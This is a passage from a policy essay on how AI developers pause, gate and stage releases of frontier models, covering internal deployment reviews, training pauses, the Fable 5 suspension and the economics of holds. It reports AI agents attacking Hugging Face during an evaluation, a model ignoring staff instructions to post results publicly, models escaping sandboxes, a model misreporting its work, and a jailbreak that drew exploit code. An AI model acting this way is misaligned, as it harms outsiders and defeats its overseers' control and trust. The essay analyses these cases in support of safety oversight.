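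Only the open-weights hold ended with a comparison against a threshold that OpenAI had published beforehand, and even that threshold is worded in a way that people have to interpret. The other three holds depended on the developer's judgement of what was good enough. Anthropic's policy has moved further towards relying on judgement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company's revised policy replaced a binary trigger for stopping training with more flexible responses.

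There is a good argument for flexibility about what can start a hold. A gate that used only the published capability thresholds would have let GPT-6.1 Astra through, because a model can misreport its own work without exceeding any of them. But if the conditions for ending a hold are also flexible, developers can easily lower the standard as the launch date approaches, and nobody outside would notice. Developers could reasonably let any serious concern start a hold, then write down within days what evidence would end it. For GPT-6.1 Astra, that might have been a maximum rate of false reports on a new set of tasks.

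### What outsiders can check

The open-weights models are the easiest to check because anyone can download them and repeat the tests behind the developer's claims. Kim and colleagues, for example, did not need OpenAI's permission to use gpt-oss-20b in their study of rare failures. The open weights also made that model's release hard to reverse.

For the other three holds, outsiders depend mainly on what the developer chooses to disclose. They know when GPT-6 Astra reached customers and under what restrictions, but they cannot see the evidence that persuaded OpenAI those restrictions were enough. Nor can they compare GPT-6.1 Astra's failure rates with those of the model still on sale.

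Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that a pause had happened, given that the company sets the original date, the new date and the conditions. The complaint is mainly about the training delay, but it also applies to the release pause, since an unannounced launch can slip unnoticed. The training delay has some outside support, because Anthropic also disclosed it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk.

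Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence. CyberScoop lists METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture among those working inside Anthropic. One of them could confirm which models the company was holding, what the classifiers scored and what score would end the pause, without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

Developers may also be holding back models that they have never announced, and the public might never hear of them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of that report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff have discussed whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back releases even when this is costly, and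 OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

Even a complete list of holds would leave out the most worrying cases, the defective models that nobody suspected and that were released as usual. Suppose a developer has held four defective models over several years. If its checks catch 80% of defective models, there were about five and it released one. If they catch only 20%, there were about 20 and it released 16. Either way, the list shows four holds. Telling the two cases apart would require counting the defects that came to light after release, as the sycophancy in GPT-4o did within days. Even that count would miss defects that users have not yet noticed.

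## Should a model be held before its developer uses it?

Holding a model back from the public protects outsiders only if the model cannot harm them before its release. That was a fair assumption when a model could only write text for the person testing it. An agent can run programs, send messages and use passwords, so it can damage other people's systems while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it for office work.

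In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving models that the public could not use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares this to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were not passengers.

### Harm before release

The more serious incident was an attack from 11 to 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been running cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards, and it attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

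OpenAI then began a broad review of what its models had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The other incident involved the model built for long tasks, which OpenAI had let some staff use. Staff told it to post its benchmark results only to the company's internal Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly, and the model followed those instead. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several other participants had already seen the method and built on it. The disclosure did little harm, but it could not be undone. If the model had published a password or a customer's records, withdrawing the post would not have helped much either.

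OpenAI's rules at the time were weakest at this early stage. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and it first said that a model might have reached that level on 7 August 2026, after the attack. Other developers may have been no stricter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), at least one company reported that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment.

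Internal use has other risks. Researchers often work with versions of a model that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so a malicious employee or a thief could get a more dangerous tool than any customer has. Models also increasingly write the code for their successors. Transformer reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. A model could deliberately influence its successor by altering a few numbers or steering researchers towards dead ends, and nobody outside the company would notice.

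### A review before each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI described a process with three stages. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Protections that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Research: OpenAI trains and tests the model | A sandbox without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
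| Internal deployment: employees use it for practical work | More of the internet, Slack, company code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring |
| External deployment: people and organisations outside OpenAI use it | Users' own computers, in products such as Codex | Alignment and system-level controls |

The protections have to change because a tightly isolated model is of little use at work. An assistant needs access to the company's code to fix it, for example. According to IT之家, once staff start using a model, OpenAI is mainly concerned that it will bypass security limits, leak data or send sensitive information to an unauthorised destination.

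The review before internal deployment is therefore probably the most important of the three. OpenAI is then relying heavily on the model's own good behaviour for the first time, and the evidence for that behaviour comes mostly from a much more restricted environment. Yet OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions and that the board's safety committee may oversee them. OpenAI would do better to make the advisory group's review compulsory for a model about to get access to internal systems.

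OpenAI also no longer treats isolation as sufficient during research. Before July, its monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs, and missed some training and other uses where models had tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

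Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) gives reinforcement learning experiments, evaluations and data processing as examples of research jobs, so the rule covers testing as well as training. An evaluation like the one in July would now need a safety case before it began.

This significantly changes the default, because researchers must justify starting a job instead of others having to justify stopping it. But a job only needs a link to an approved case, so a researcher could carelessly link one that doesn't fit. For example, a researcher whose team has approval to test a model on mathematics problems might attach the same case to a hacking test with more tools. The hacking test would then meet the requirement without any relevant evidence. Each approval should name the model, tools and safeguards it covers,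 and lapse if any of them changes.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then checked the jobs one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed more changes. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which makes sense because stopping safety research can prolong a hold.

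OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and used the time to attack and strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

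On 20 September, 23 days later, a model in training gained limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) reports that this exposed users' images. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Although the isolation had failed, another model monitoring the run detected the incident, according to OpenAI, as reported by the Russian news site The Insider.

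OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October. Before that, it had teams of agents try to break out of the research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also decided to train frontier models without live internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

The agents' results suggest that OpenAI ended the first pause too early. After July, it had cut many connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". A search on this scale before the August restart might have found many of these weaknesses.

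The evidence for the October restart is better but still limited. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A route that takes more effort could still exist. The conclusion also depends on the monitors being reliable. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported a weakness they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

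### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic has put a hold even earlier in the process, postponing pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay, although CyberScoop notes that Anthropic's models were among those that escaped testing environments over the summer.

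Nobody can inspect or test a model that does not exist yet, so the decision to end this hold has to rest on a finding about the company's preparations. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists several. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and is improving its training data and environments. Before adopting a major new algorithm, it also assesses whether the algorithm would make a model harder to monitor.

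Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but outsiders can conclude little from that number without knowing how serious the issues were and how many remain. The condition for starting in January is vague too. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. Outsiders could hold the company to that much more easily if it listed the protections that must be working by then.

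Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while testing continued. It will try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, nobody may use the model for research to make future models more capable. Security, alignment and other safety work is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use.

The purpose of the hold is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei wants a law that would require a 60- to 90-day hold on new models with significantly greater capabilities. It would also let regulators block training and internal deployment, as well as commercial release.

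A 14-day wait slows research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research s₁ times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it s₂ times as fast. A wait of W days then sets the researchers back by

W × (1 − s₁/s₂) days

measured at the new, faster pace. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, so take s₂ as 2. If the old model already made research 1.8 times as fast, a 14-day wait costs only 1.4 days, and a 90-day wait costs 9. If the old model gave no help at all, the costs are 7 and 45 days.

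The wait therefore slows research most when a new model is much better than the last, which is when caution is most useful. When the improvement is ordinary, the wait barely slows research, and its main benefit is the chance to examine the model before its work becomes part of the next one.

### What can a developer learn in 14 days?

Two weeks is long enough for tests that a developer can run in parallel. A company running 100 one-hour sessions at a time can finish 30,000 in 12.5 days. If the model misbehaves in none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate under those conditions. The company can also replay old sessions in which an earlier model misbehaved. OpenAI did this before it restored staff access to its long-task model. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be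 low severity.

Long tasks are much harder to test in 14 days. If each takes a week, the same 100 places produce only 200 results, and a clean record leaves an upper bound of 1.5%. A month-long task cannot finish at all. This is a problem because the long-task model's persistence gave it more chances to do something unwanted.

Two weeks is also unlikely to be enough to find a hidden objective. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had about that much working time and did no better than guessing. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for an outside assessment like Transluce's six-week visit to OpenAI, but not for one like Apollo's, which took four months. More time would help only if the auditors had methods that worked.

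Some evidence cannot be gathered during the wait, however long it lasts. If a model plants a subtle error in an experiment, researchers may discover it only when a later result is inconsistent with the experiment's. And because the rule keeps the model out of capabilities research, when the wait ends Anthropic will have no record of how the model behaves in that work.

The exemption for safety work provides the closest substitute, since alignment research uses many of the same skills and tools. But a model that covertly opposed its developer would have the most to gain from sabotaging the research meant to detect it, so people should check the model's safety work especially carefully during those 14 days.

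It can also be hard to say which work counts as safety. OpenAI found that its long-task model was worse at remembering instructions late in a long session. Training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer, but a model that remembers its instructions is also better at long tasks. Under Anthropic's rule, people could reasonably disagree about whether that project is alignment or capabilities. Someone outside the project should decide, and record the decision.

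The wait would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an evaluation. As Mathur describes it, the trial lasts a set period and restricts one type of use, so the developer still needs a separate standard for letting the model use tools or giving it to staff.

### Testing is already a use

A rule against running a model until tests have cleared it would be impossible to follow, because testing requires running the model. Testing can also be more dangerous than ordinary work, because evaluators may remove a model's refusals, give it hacking tools and encourage it to succeed in order to find out how much damage it could do. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards for this type of test.

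The solution is to require different evidence for different amounts of access. Before the first test, the developer cannot know much about the model's behaviour, so it needs evidence that the sandbox would contain the model even if it behaved badly. Good results there can then justify a little more access, with monitoring and a way to stop the model, and so on up to ordinary staff use.

The evidence about the sandbox also has a weakness, because the developer usually has to collect it with older models. OpenAI's earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, whereas the long-task model often kept trying, so a sandbox that had contained the earlier models had not been tested as hard. Attacking the sandbox with partly trained versions of the new model helps, but the finished model may be more capable than any of them.

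Strict isolation also makes test results less informative. Testers cannot see how a model would behave with internet access if it has none, and a model that recognises the artificial setting may behave unusually well. OpenAI concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so it favours limited internal deployment, in which a few employees use the model under close monitoring and OpenAI can pause it.

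That approach found real problems in the long-task model. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi credits OpenAI with taking a useful system offline to fix them. But he warns that a developer that only patches each failure as it appears is "sitting on a time bomb", because the model keeps its underlying tendency to get around its limits and becomes better at doing so. The repaired model, like any successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, should have to do better on tests that the repairs did not target.

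This leaves some risk that no internal gate can remove. For most models the risk is probably worth taking, since the alternative is to know less about a model that the developer may eventually release. The risk would be hard to justify if a model could cause a catastrophe the first time it escaped. In that case the developer has to decide before training whether to create the model at all.

### Can outsiders tell whether the gate works?

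Customers can't see when a developer's staff start using an unreleased model, so the developer could skip an internal review, shorten a wait or approve a weak safety case without anyone outside knowing. The public first heard of the July attack from Hugging Face, five days before OpenAI announced its own role. If a model had instead quietly sabotaged an experiment inside OpenAI, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

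The 14-day wait is particularly easy to get around because Anthropic decides when training has finished and whether a model advances the frontier. It could start counting the days before a last round of training, or describe a substantial improvement as a minor update. There is no evidence that Anthropic intends to do this, but a competitor legally bound by the same rule would have a strong incentive to.

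OpenAI has published little that would help outsiders judge how well its controls work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't said how often it uses its new system for stopping research jobs, or how many false alarms have led to a stop. A low number of stops could mean either that the models behave well or that the monitor misses bad behavior, so these figures would be much more useful if OpenAI also published the share of staged attempts that the monitor caught.

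Embedded evaluators are the most promising answer. In his September essay, Amodei argued that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The first assessments at OpenAI focus on training and internal use, but they may show that a model behaved well without showing whether it went through the required reviews.

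Checking the reviews should be easier than judging the model. A register like the one medicine manufacturers keep could list when each version finished training, who cleared it for which use and when staff first ran it. An evaluator could pick 50 research jobs at random and ask for the safety case behind each. If the company had skipped the safety case for 10% of its jobs, the chance that the sample included none of those jobs would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The evaluator could publish the result without revealing what the jobs were for.

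## Can a staged release find what testing missed?

After a model passes its internal reviews, its developer can release it in stages, opening it to a small group, watching what happens and then deciding whether to admit a larger one. Each decision is a gate, and much of the evidence for it comes from the previous group's use. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends trying frontier models in limited, experimental settings before considering full deployment, and adapting the rollout to the results. It describes the practice as an "emerging and less-explored guardrail".

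Users try things that no tester thought of, and they try far more things than a test team could. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem, because the model is in real use.

### How much can a first stage reveal?

Suppose a model has a defect that causes a failure once in 100,000 uses. If the developer runs 10,000 realistic tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.10

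so the tests miss the defect about 90% of the time. A first stage of a million uses should produce about 10 failures, and a billion uses about 10,000.

But the developer learns of a failure only if somebody notices and reports it. If people report 5% of failures, a million uses produce an average of 0.5 reports. When failures are rare and independent, the chance of getting no reports is e^(−m), where m is the average number and e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one report is therefore

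1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39

| Uses in the stage | Expected failures | Expected reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 million | 100 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 500 | Almost 100% |

Users probably won't report this defect during a first stage of a million uses, but they almost certainly will during a second stage of 10 million. By the end of the second stage, the model will have failed about 110 times, compared with 10,000 times in a billion uses. In this example people report only 5% of failures, so if the first stage produces no reports, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 failures in 100,000 uses, which is six times the true rate.

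On average, the model fails 20 times before anyone reports a failure, however rare the defect is. Staging can't reduce that number, but it limits how many more failures occur while the developer investigates. If the developer needs five days to confirm the report and withdraw the model, a full release with 100 million uses a day would produce another 5,000 failures in that time, while a first stage with 100,000 uses a day would produce 5.

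The developer can also monitor for failures instead of waiting for complaints. If monitoring raises the share of failures noticed from 5% to 50%, the first stage has a 99.3% chance of revealing the defect. Without monitoring, the developer would have to expose ten times as many users to get the same chance.

The length of the stage also matters, because people notice some failures late. A security hole in a program may stay hidden for months. If only a fifth of reports arrive within two weeks, a two-week stage has about a 10% chance of revealing the defect instead of 39%.

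Even a frequent problem can get through a staged release if nobody counts it as a failure. Trial users of the faulty GPT-4o update liked its flattery. Bengio and colleagues recommend studying effects on mental health through real-world trials with a cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials. Doctors running a clinical trial check on every participant and usually compare them with people who did not get the treatment, so they can detect harm that patients do not connect with the drug. A developer could similarly follow volunteers for some months and compare them with people still using the previous model.

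### From GPT-2 to Gemini 4 Argon

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It published the second in May, the third in August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Meanwhile, researchers at several universities studied the larger versions.

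OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size. Anyone could download each version and OpenAI could not recall it, so each stage could inform only the decision about the next size. The lack of visible misuse was also fairly weak evidence, because spammers do not disclose which software they use and had less reason to use a small model than a large one.

The main staged releases of 2026 kept the weights on the developer's machines and restricted who could use the model.

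| Model | Who got access first | Why | What would widen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations | To let defenders find flaws before attackers had similar tools | Better cyber safeguards, for later models of similar ability |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Selected organisations, with full cyber capabilities only for a small group of testers | Critical cyber capability | Approval for less restricted cyber use |
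| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Vetted cyber defenders and Google's own staff | To prevent misuse by hackers and help defenders | Testers' feedback and stronger safeguards |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners given access to Mythos Preview through the programme of the same name. The partners used the model to scan their own code and found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations once they met its security requirements. 9to5Mac (2026) cites a report that Samsung and NATO were among them.

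Those results are good evidence that early access helped defenders. They also justify caution about wider access, because an attacker with the same model could have found many of the same flaws. The benefit of a head start depends on how many flaws the partners fix before others get comparable tools, and finding a flaw often takes less time than getting every hospital or bank to install the fix.

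Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quotes the company's plan to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs and try them first on a less risky Opus model. This is sensible, since a hole in the safeguards would do less damage on that model. But attackers also have less reason to look for holes in a weaker model's safeguards, so a trial that turns up few holes may make the safeguards seem stronger than they are.

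OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra mainly by capability, limiting most users to the version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It gave selected organisations access on 3 September and planned to admit paying ChatGPT users within days. It also planned to loosen the cyber limits for approved users through a programme called Daybreak. A few days of use by selected organisations can reveal only fairly common defects.

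Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company gave the US government early access and planned to collect testers' feedback before a wider release. Outside defenders joined through a scheme that Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes. Google checks each applicant's security history and ethical record. Partners can give access only to their own security teams, must track how employees use it, and may not share or resell it.

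According to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*, Google was working before the wider release to prevent misuse in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks, make the model harder to hijack with hidden instructions, secure its test environments, and monitor the model's reasoning and actions so that it could stop a task. Google had already said that paid API customers and AI Ultra subscribers would get access next, but had given no date, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

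On 13 October, after a restricted stage of 13 days, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use the model. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* notes that people on the free plan still could not. The restricted stage may have been long enough to fix problems that testers met every day, but it left little time for late reports. Outsiders also cannot tell which results would have delayed the wider release, so it is hard to know how far this stage acted as a gate.

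### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A developer using staged release also needs to be able to reverse a stage. Anthropic had to do this soon after 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

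On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both models. The order came from the Department of Commerce on national security grounds, according to McCann (2026) in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to immediately block access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

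Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak behind the order. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

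If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, the suspension was largely a false alarm. But the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. The technique might also have worked on more dangerous tasks. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports Anthropic's objection that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad jailbreak, but a lack of evidence after a few days does not rule one out.

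During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The new classifier probably helped to end the suspension, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

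The suspension shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model it hosts itself. But Anthropic could not separate the users covered by the order from everyone else, so the withdrawal also affected people outside the order. Defenders lost Mythos 5 even though Amazon's report was about the safeguards on Fable 5. A developer that verifies users as it admits them could close one group's access without affecting the others.

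The dispute about severity might also have been shorter with an agreed scale. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question, which would be a reason to repair the safeguard while keeping the model available. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the developer assigned the scores, and if the developer and the government agreed beforehand which score would require withdrawing the model.

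### Which harms can staging catch?

Staging works best when a harm is frequent, easy to notice and reversible. Suppose a coding agent deletes the wrong file in 1 task out of 1,000. In a first stage of 100,000 tasks, it would do so about 100 times. Users would notice many of the missing files and restore them from backups, and the developer could withdraw the agent before most customers had tried it.

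A staged release is a poor way to detect the risk of a rare catastrophe. If a model causes one in every 10 million uses, there is about a 90% chance that a million uses will pass without one. In the other 10% of cases, the developer discovers the defect through the catastrophe itself. Evidence about such harms has to come from somewhere other than use, and near misses such as blocked attempts are much more valuable than a first month without incident.

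A model released to only a few users can also harm people outside that group. Hugging Face, for example, was not taking part in OpenAI's cyber evaluations when the agents attacked it. If an agent damages an outsider's server, the owner may not know which model was responsible or that a staged release is under way, so their complaint may never reach the developer. The developer can partly make up for this by keeping records of what its agents do on other people's systems and giving outsiders an easy way to report damage.

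Problems also go unseen when the first users differ from later ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1 out of 1,000 conversations with people in distress, and 1% of public conversations are with such people. The overall rate is then one failure in 100,000 uses, the same as before. If the first users are security engineers, and only 1 in 10,000 of their conversations involves someone in distress, a million uses would produce an average of 0.1 failures instead of 10. If people report 5% of failures, the chance that the first stage reveals the defect falls from 39% to about 0.5%.

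Vetted defenders are a particularly poor test of safeguards against misuse. They have little reason to attack the filters, and some of them use a version with fewer filters, as reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Good results from that group therefore provide almost no evidence of whether the public version will refuse a criminal.

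A random sample of ordinary customers would represent later users much better, but it would include some of the people the vetting is meant to exclude. For a model with dangerous abilities, the developer could start with vetted users, have specialists attack the public safeguards, and then admit a small random sample before everyone else. Even this sequence would not catch a model that deliberately behaved well until it had wider access.

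Theft of the weights bypasses every stage, so security has to be adequate before the first outsider gets access. A stolen account is a smaller problem, because the developer can close it, but it becomes more likely as more partners get access. If each of 200 partners had an independent 0.5% chance a year of letting an intruder use its access, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Google's rules on login security and record-keeping address this risk.

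A developer cannot reverse a release stage once it has published the model's weights. Hosting the model for some months first may reveal ordinary failures while the developer can still correct them. But users of the hosted version cannot retrain it to remove its refusals unless the developer lets them, so those months provide little evidence about what people will do with the downloaded version. Bengio and colleagues consider careful filtering of the training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release, and a developer has to filter the data before the model has any users.

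## Can a hold last when competitors keep releasing?

While a developer holds a model back, its rivals can keep releasing theirs. Some customers will switch, and the developer still has to pay for the computers it rented to serve them. Whether the hold is worth this cost depends on how likely the model is to have a serious defect, how likely the hold is to reveal it, and how much harm finding it would prevent.

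### How long is a hold worth?

Let p be the chance that the model has a serious defect, d the chance that the hold finds it, L the loss the developer would avoid by finding it, and C the cost of each week of delay. A hold of w weeks pays if

p × d × L > C × w

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a defect that would cause $50 billion of damage, and the hold has a 50% chance of finding it. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $500 million. If delay costs $100 million a week, a hold of up to five weeks is worth its cost.

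In practice d depends on the length of the hold. Suppose each week of testing has a 20% chance of finding a defect that the earlier weeks missed. The first week then has an expected value of $200 million, the second $160 million, the third $128 million, the fourth about $102 million and the fifth about $82 million. The developer should stop after the fourth week, because the fifth costs more than it is expected to save. If the testers have no method that could find the defect, d is zero and even one week is wasted.

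A loss of $100 million a week is plausible for a large developer. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the company's latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old, so roughly $1 billion a week depends on recent releases. Delaying one model would cost much less than that, because customers can keep using the current ones. If the delay cost a tenth of that revenue, the loss would be about $100 million a week.

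Developers can't easily make up the weeks lost to a hold. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that companies earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Many of their costs also continue during a hold. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments of about $269 billion for computing, largely regardless of how much it uses.

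### Who pays for the defect?

The calculation so far includes everyone's losses. A developer bears most of the cost of its own delay, but much of the damage from a defect may fall on other people, such as the owner of a server that an agent breaks into. If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, holding saves it an expected $50 million, which is enough to justify only half a week of delay from its own point of view.

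Delay can also cost the developer more than it costs society. Suppose $80 million of the weekly $100 million is profit that moves to rivals whose models do the job about as well. The rivals gain that $80 million, so society loses only $20 million a week.

| Whose gains and losses count | Expected saving | Weekly cost of delay | Longest worthwhile hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, if no business moves to rivals | $500 million | $100 million | 5 weeks |
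| Everyone's, if $80 million a week moves to rivals | $500 million | $20 million | 25 weeks |
| The developer's, if it holds alone | $50 million | $100 million | Half a week |
| The developer's, if its rivals hold too | $50 million | $20 million | 2.5 weeks |

A developer loses less by waiting under a joint hold, because its customers have no better model to switch to. But in this example it would still wait much less than is best for everyone, since it bears only a tenth of the damage. Making it liable for more of the harm would help, though a company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds its assets. thezvi and Amodei both want to keep liability but doubt that it is enough alone.

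A rival's release can also reduce the benefit of holding. If criminals could do 80% of the same damage with the rival's model, the hold prevents only the other 20%, and its value to society falls from $500 million to $100 million. This applies to dangerous abilities that several models share, but not to a model that deceives its own users, because another company's release doesn't make those users any safer.

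### Signs of pressure

The best-known sign of competitive pressure is the *Financial Times* report of April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some researchers at OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests of nearly final models.

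Automation does little to speed up a specialist's search for an unfamiliar defect. Some of the complaints were anonymous, but the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said openly that AI companies were all in a rush. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the change was due to competition.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the danger would already have risen, so its own safeguards could prevent less of it. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

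These conditions are useful, especially the public announcement. But "stronger than the other developer's" is a low requirement if the other developer has almost none. If OpenAI relaxed its rules, a third company with a similar clause could relax its own in response, and standards could fall in several small steps that each seemed harmless.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its policy without the earlier commitment to pause development if it could not make a model adequately safe. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns in the policy that some future safeguards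 may be difficult or impossible without collective action by the industry.

The argument is coherent, but any developer can make it, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The exception for a company with a large lead may rarely apply, because, as Yeni Şafak notes, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead in the market for long. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published on thezvi, gives a similar first reading of the October prospectus, in which Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own, apart from hosting embedded evaluators.

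### The delays of late 2026

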